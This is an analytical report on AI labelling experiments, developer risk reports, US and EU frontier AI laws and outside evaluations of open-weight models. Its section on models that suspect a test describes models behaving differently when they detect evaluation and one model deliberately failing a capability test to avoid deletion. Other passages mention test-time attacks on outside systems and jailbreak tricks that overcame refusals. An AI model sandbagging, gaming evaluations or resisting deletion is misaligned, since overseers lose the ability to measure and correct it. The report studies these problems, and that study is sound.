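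Trusting unmarked headlines more is therefore sensible if independent checkers choose what to mark. Under self-declaration, the people behind the worst items decide whether to label them. If harmless AI illustrations are labelled and deceptive fakes are not, fakes make up a slightly larger share of unlabelled pictures, just as fraud made up a larger share of unlabelled mail in the "ADV:" example. Readers should then trust an unlabelled picture slightly less than before, but there is a danger that they will trust it more.

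Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with news photographs, and judged whether the event in each picture had happened. In two of the three groups, half the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), about a fifth as much as the labels lowered belief in the images that carried them.

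But that average covers both photographs and unlabelled AI images. Trust in the photographs rose by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, while trust in the AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance. If most of the extra trust goes to real photographs, readers are better off, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on some political posts made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works*, which also used political images, found only limited evidence of this effect.

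When the concern is misinformation, whether people believe a false claim matters more than whether they think an image is authentic. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the EU, judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last saw labels of which a third were wrong.

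People who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, which an accurate AI labelling system would leave unlabelled. They may have assumed that the platform had labelled every false post, or been so alert to AI that they forgot about older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in an earlier experiment with AI-labelled headlines, and suggest that pictures and text may affect people differently.

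Participants also relied on wrong labels. When some of the AI images had no label, participants were worse at recognising the false claims that went with AI images. But they didn't simply trust the system, since 67.3% of the group where every label was correct said they had noticed AI images without one.

### Items with a label

In two experiments that used only misleading AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the image's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. These figures are averages across several label wordings. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In their own German experiment, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" each lowered belief by a little under 0.3.

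The benefit of labeling can look very small in percentage terms. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it was not.

Labels also made people doubt true claims that came with AI images. People who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on a standard measure of this was 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the group without labels, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The damage to true news may be limited for now, because few news agencies illustrate stories with realistic AI images. The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that paired true claims with such images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true.

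*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* likewise found that labels reduced belief in true posts and willingness to share them. Much of this research uses volunteers from survey websites, who may not be typical. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults and gave half of them an article labelled as AI-generated. That half rated the article less accurate than the other half did, though the label had few wider effects.

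In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use in text posts about science made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. The image experiments found the opposite for false claims, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*It Works When It Works* found no effect of AI labels on whether people believed a post or wanted to engage with it. The labels did convince people that a person had played less of a part in making the image, whether or not it came from AI. Somebody who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could therefore post it with the AI box ticked.

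Labels seem to weaken the effect of a written argument even less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on this shift, on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it, although 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

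This makes sense, because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, whereas a picture of a flood is evidence of a flood only if a camera was there. A propagandist who deals in policy arguments may lose little by labelling them honestly, but then the label does little to protect readers.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral wrong, and some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. The video still influenced those who were warned. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a fake witness who accused somebody else of a crime, and found that giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

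### Silence in a laboratory game

Unraveling, the process by which silence comes to mean bad news, depends on readers assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists test this assumption with a game. For example, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess.

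If receivers treat silence as a 1, every sender with a higher number does better by showing it. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. When all five numbers are equally likely, the silent senders' numbers average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by one point.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a disclosure game in which senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. How much they hid depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

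People who believe a fake picture in their feed usually never find out, so they don't learn how far to trust unlabelled pictures. By contrast, users constantly correct a spam filter by reporting the messages it missed. Scepticism about undeclared items is therefore easier to build into software than to expect from readers.

The game differs from a social media feed because every sender has a number to reveal, while most people who post a picture without an AI label have nothing to declare. The result applies most directly to cases like a restaurant that could display its hygiene grade in the window but doesn't.

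### The cost of admitting AI use

*The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments, and in every one, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds, and had more than 5,000 participants, according to Verdict. Disclosure still reduced trust when a law or company rule required it.

Trust also fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Explaining why AI was used may help more. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better to an AI-generated news image when the stated reason was to protect somebody's privacy than when it was to save money. They still trusted the organisation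 less than if it had used a photograph.

Social media users have a similar reason not to disclose their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI-labelled posts attracted less engagement, and point out that this could discourage disclosure. People who are not adversarial actors, such as a student who tidies up an essay with a chatbot or a charity that illustrates a leaflet with AI, also have a motive not to disclose.

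The usual argument for disclosing AI use, despite the loss of trust, is that being caught is worse. Schilke, one of the researchers behind *The transparency dilemma*, told the University of Arizona that trust "drops even further if somebody else exposes you". The experiments support this, but whether disclosing preserves more trust than hiding also depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15, hiding loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, written by the researchers, makes a similar point, that the threat of exposure can motivate compliance if an organisation enforces its policy strictly, for example with AI detectors.

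The trust penalty for disclosure may fade as AI use becomes normal. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only if people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. If that holds more widely, honest disclosure reduces trust most while only some people use AI and would reduce it less if nearly everyone did.

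### When partial labelling leaves readers worse off

A label on a false item reduces belief in it, but seeing labels on some items can increase belief in false items that have none. Call the reduction d, the increase s and the share of false items with a label c. Labelling lowers average belief in false items only if c × d > (1 − c) × s, or c > s ÷ (s + d). The table applies this condition to three experiments with figures for both effects.

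| Experiment | Outcome | Labelled false items | Unlabelled false items | Share that must carry a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, "Disputed" tag | Perceived accuracy, 0 to 1 | −0.033 | +0.009 | 21% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" stamp | Would consider sharing | −13.7 points | +6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, "AI-generated" | Belief that the event happened, 0 to 1 | −0.091 | +0.011 (could be chance) | 11% |

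If platforms really label about a third of deepfakes, the labels probably do slightly more good than harm among deepfakes. But AI labels don't apply to false posts illustrated with ordinary photographs. If, for example, 20 of every 100 false posts use AI images and a third of those are labeled, only about 7% of all false posts carry a label, which is below every figure in the last column.

That comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the effect on unlabelled items should shrink as labels become rarer. In the fact-checking example, if checkers examined a tenth of the headlines instead of half, the chance that an unmarked headline was true would rise only from 50% to 53%. Readers would be worse off mainly if they believed the platform labelled far more than it did. Publicity about a new labelling law could easily give them that impression.

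A fake that someone deliberately leaves unlabelled may do much more damage than a labelled one, so a small rise in belief in unlabelled fakes could outweigh a larger fall in belief in labelled ones. If each share of an unlabelled fake in the "FALSE" experiment did three times as much harm as a share of a labelled one, the proportion of fakes that needed a label would rise from 32% to 58%. The penalty for honesty also discourages harmless users from adding labels, so a missing label is an even poorer guide to who is hiding something.

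Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamp suggests that marking authentic material as well could help. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose provenance records support it, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend wider use of such labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label but did not include one in their experiment. Marking authentic material might not work as well as the "TRUE" stamp, because fact-checkers had verified the stamped headlines, whereas a genuine picture can still be used to support a lie.

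### From a survey to a real feed

All these effects were measured in settings where people were unusually likely to notice labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify false claims, put the label in the corner of the image in black on white, and asked about each post in turn. People on social media typically look at a post for a few seconds, and on Instagram many of the labels appear only after a click.

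Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested something closer to ordinary reading. They gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. Demand changed little on average, and people were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. Readers who don't notice a label can't draw conclusions from it, or from its absence on the next picture.

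Less noticeable labels would probably weaken both the warning effect and the implied truth effect. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the warning effect in both of the 2020 experiments, even though the second used a much bolder stamp. If that ratio also holds when readers pay less attention, the share of false items that need a label would stay about the same, but the total benefit or harm would be smaller.

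The experiments were also short. Participants saw 12 to 32 posts and headlines in a single sitting, and half of these were false or AI-generated. Someone who sees labels every day for a year might stop noticing them, or might see enough unlabelled fakes to stop taking a missing label as a sign that a post is real. A platform could find out by showing labels to a random half of its users for several months and then testing both halves on the same unlabelled fakes.

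## Developers' own reports of dangerous capabilities: what the documents contain and who publishes them

AI developers also make declarations about the models themselves. People in the experiments misread "AI-generated" labels, even though these give only yes-or-no information. A safety report has to describe how dangerous a model could be and how sure its developer is, and it can run to nearly 200 pages. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and few readers could repeat the work.

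### From a test to a report

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how a product could lead to serious harm. For example, a chatbot might guide a novice through steps they could not manage alone in making a dangerous virus. Testing this directly would be too dangerous, so the developer chooses safer tasks that require the same skills. Testers might ask the model to find mistakes in a laboratory procedure, or compare how well novices plan an experiment with and without its help.

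The developer also sets a threshold above which it will treat the model as dangerous. It compares the test result with this threshold to decide which safeguards the model needs, such as a filter for questions about viruses or tighter security for the weights.

Each step leaves room for choice, so developers can all report truthfully and still reach different conclusions. Suppose novices given a week complete 24% of a laboratory planning task with the model's help. A developer whose threshold is 30% reports that the model is below it and releases it without a filter. A developer with a threshold of 20% would have to add one. Another developer gives the novices only an afternoon and measures 15%, which is below both thresholds.

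A regulator can check for an "ADV:" label by reading the message, but to check one of these reports, it would have to know what the developer could have tested and didn't.

### One report, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), AI research done by AI, and chemical and biological weapons.

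The part on automated research covers the danger that models take over the work of building better models, and that people then struggle to add safeguards in time. Anthropic's threshold is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". It judged that its models had not reached this threshold and kept the risk at "low", but it was less confident than before.

One reason is that the tests have become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary published the day after the report (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models now score close to the maximum. If one model solves 97 tasks out of 100 and its successor solves 99, the successor could be slightly better or many times better. The developer then has to rely on softer evidence, such as asking its staff how they use the model.

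Anthropic argues from eight claims about misalignment because no single score could settle the question. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. Others include that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining catastrophes. If the first claim is wrong, several others could fail with it, because a model that could hide its abilities might also pass the alignment tests and get around the monitoring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

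Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", which SiliconANGLE attributes to incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during tests. Anthropic's earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons was honest but wrong, and the company revised it after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

The report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic had not released. Anthropic described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest public model at the time, and "heavily used" by its own staff. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyber risk is not one of the core threat models. Anthropic's report also does not cover the month before it came out.

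### What the laws require

Anthropic published all this largely by choice, but some reporting is now compulsory under California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

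The law does not set thresholds or specify which tests to run. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so. The law bans materially false statements, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This exception seems fair because a test can give the wrong answer, but it means a prosecutor would need to know what people inside the company believed.

The law holds a company to its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can breach. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the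 one that passed.

A company that writes its own framework can also claim to know best what it means. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

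Developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A cyberattack that a model carries out on its own falls under "catastrophic risk" only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's database and does modest damage could therefore go unreported.

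The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company with the full set of duties. If an honest report would delay a launch and cost a developer $20 million, the developer would save money by hiding the result even if it were certain to pay one such fine. This calculation leaves out damage to its reputation, which could easily be larger than the fine.

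New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that are also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

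Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to arrange an independent audit every year, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors can run their own tests or only check that the company followed its own procedures.

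The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose the same maximum fines as for unmarked AI output, up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

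A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI output, explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified ones. The public may see only a summary of the report or none of it.

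Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law and created legal uncertainty. No major Chinese developer was on the list. As with the marking code, companies that do not sign are still bound by the law.

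Outsiders can see very little of what developers have filed so far. SB 53 exempts from California's public records law both incident reports and the summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services about models they use internally. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. Enforcement is also at an early stage, although the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had demanded information from OpenAI about a security incident.

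Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat the California law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They say the state still has to decide basic questions, such as how detailed a framework should be and how to sort through incident information. A vague framework could satisfy a lenient regulator while giving the public almost no information.

### Developers below the threshold or out of reach

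A developer can fall outside these laws because its model took too little computing power to train. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot said that its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion tokens of training data. That gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold and 3% of California's. Later models may have needed more, but efficient training can keep a capable model below a fixed threshold.

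California's revenue test leaves another gap. A small company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts, such as the release date and the supported languages, but does not have to publish test results. It must also report critical incidents and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, and acknowledged in the law that their models might one day need rules too.

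The problem with foreign developers is enforcing the rules more than wording them. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market. But if people can download the weights from a public website, the model reaches Europe even if its developer never answers the AI Office. A fine is a much weaker threat to a company without European assets or customers.

### How developers score

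Researchers can compare what companies publish even when they cannot check whether it is true. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, lists 100 facts about a company's main model and business and gives the company one point for each it discloses. The average score in December 2025 was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may be because the index used new questions and scored a different group of companies.

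The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F. The grades cover safety research, plans and governance as well as disclosure, and involve more judgement than the transparency scores.

| Developer | Transparency index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
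| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored almost as well as OpenAI for transparency but much worse for safety. A company can gain transparency points by describing how a model works or what people are allowed to do with it, without saying whether the model could help make a weapon. IBM came first in the transparency index with a score of 95, although it does not build the most capable models. A transparency score alone is therefore not a reliable guide to what a company discloses about dangerous capability evaluations.

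An earlier edition of the AI Safety Index, from July 2025, found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reported substantial tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The four that did not included two American companies, Meta and xAI, as well as two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against their 2023 promises to the US government. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The researchers could score only public information, so a zero might mean poor security or good security that the company had not disclosed.

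Some developers have published their reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI published its safety document for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model in July 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it did not regard as a frontier model. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish by the day of release, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so calling a release experimental should no longer justify a delay. A developer can still argue that a model is not new or different enough to need a report.

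The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies with new or updated safety plans, including the developers of the most widely used models. But a plan commits a company to less than a test result does, because it describes how the company would respond to a danger, not whether it has found one.

### Moonshot's hacking scores

Moonshot has reported one dangerous capability in some detail. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%.

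This declaration is useful, and partly unflattering to Moonshot. The new model gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the filtering, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. A reader could reasonably conclude that the new model was far more useful to an attacker than its predecessor.

But a hacking score alone leaves out most of the sequence from threat model to safeguards. Readers cannot tell from it how much the model could help with a biological weapon, or what score would have led Moonshot to withhold the weights. Moonshot released them on 4 November. Since then, anyone with enough hardware and suitable data has been able to train the missing skills back into the model, and the published 81% may be too low for those altered versions.

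Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, it trained a copy of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then tested that copy and published the results. Testing the altered copy gives a better idea of what a determined user could do than testing the released model. It is also expensive, and a smaller company would struggle to do it as well.

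If a developer reports little about a model that anyone can download, governments and independent laboratories can test it themselves without the developer's permission, but they have to ask the developer if they want to look inside a closed model.

### Whether to believe the reports

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one on the risk of sabotage after Anthropic shared an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

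METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it was small, the answers were not detailed enough, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release suggested that the model could not do the research.

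In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

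The limits on what current models can do are a worrying reason for reassurance, because they tend to disappear with the next model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Soon afterwards METR began working under different terms. According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis.

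The first results were two documents in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. But they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had reported no such crossing. People who saw much of the same evidence could reach different answers because the tests had saturated and the threshold was defined by the pace of research.

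Evaluators' better access did not mean that the public saw more. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Ding's model describes this problem, in which warnings speed up rivals, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

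There is some reason to believe what the companies publish. Anthropic's August report includes damaging admissions, among them an episode in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, according to Mowshowitz's outline. A company set on hiding its problems would be unlikely to volunteer that. But readers can't tell from an admission how many similar episodes a company left out or never noticed. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an incident that an earlier search had missed, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

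Employees can also expose false reports. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the group. The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a published score is wrong may have to rely on general employment law for protection.

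### Models that suspect a test

Even an honest developer with well-designed tests may get the wrong answer if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that more capable models may be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 revealed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so developers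 who searched its answers for signs of suspicion would have missed most cases.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) gave evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. These percentages do not form a trend. Mentioning a test unprompted, identifying one correctly and merely considering the possibility are different behaviours. A model that always suspected a test would also score highly, even though it could not tell tests from real use.

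A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn reported that, in some experiments, removing this suspicion increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1%. If it suspects 96%, the developer will measure 0.2%. The published figure would improve fivefold with no change in the model's behaviour in real use.

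Capability tests have a slightly different weakness, which is that a model can fail them on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A high score on a hacking test is still good evidence of hacking skill, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. A report that a model failed a dangerous test is therefore less reliable than a report that it passed, and developers usually need the failures to justify a release.

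Inspectors cannot fix this by repeating the company's tests, because the model may detect their tests too. They would need tests that look more like real use, records of the model's behaviour after release, or ways to examine its internal workings for signs that it has detected a test.

### How far the comparison with spam holds

The largest frontier developers, unlike most spammers, have offices, bank accounts and business customers who might ask for a safety report before signing a contract. A regulator knows whom to ask for a missing report and can collect a fine. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of catching a company that publishes nothing is close to 100%.

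A report that leaves out a bad result is much less likely to be caught. Outsiders cannot tell how many tests a developer ran and did not mention, so a missing result is as hard to interpret as the theory predicts. SB 53 reduces that uncertainty a little by requiring large developers to say in advance how they will assess catastrophic risk, but they still choose the assessment.

It is also unclear whether customers punish developers for not publishing a report. xAI offered Grok 4 for six weeks without one. A report could work as a credential if large buyers refused models that lacked it, but they would have to want the safety information more than the model.

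Outsiders have the least information about models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model until the company makes it available to others, so a company can use a model like Model 2 for months to write software and produce training data before that report is due. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. The four took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered one month. California requires large developers to send summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them in confidence. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer writes to the office to set another reasonable schedule.

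## Independent tests and incident cases: learning what developers did not declare, and what follows when they do

Governments and independent laboratories can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, and several have done so with Chinese models whose developers published little about dangerous capabilities.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek trailed on nearly every benchmark. In a test of safeguards, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

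That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable, after tests of hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Digital Today reports that it performed most like OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

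Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The company was one of the four without substantial reported tests in the AI Safety Index of July 2025. CAISI rated the model's hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

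CAISI's results need checking against another evaluator's, because its job includes assessing competition with foreign AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented its first DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes similar work. It gave each model 70 hacking tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others at the level of a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, including Opus 4.6, so the British and American testers agree on its nearest match. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal.

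AISI also uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on this network and on 41 tasks in which a model must exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The table gives the results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

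| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the Chrome tasks | 24% | 32% | – |
| Chrome tasks that ended with the model able to run any code it liked | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

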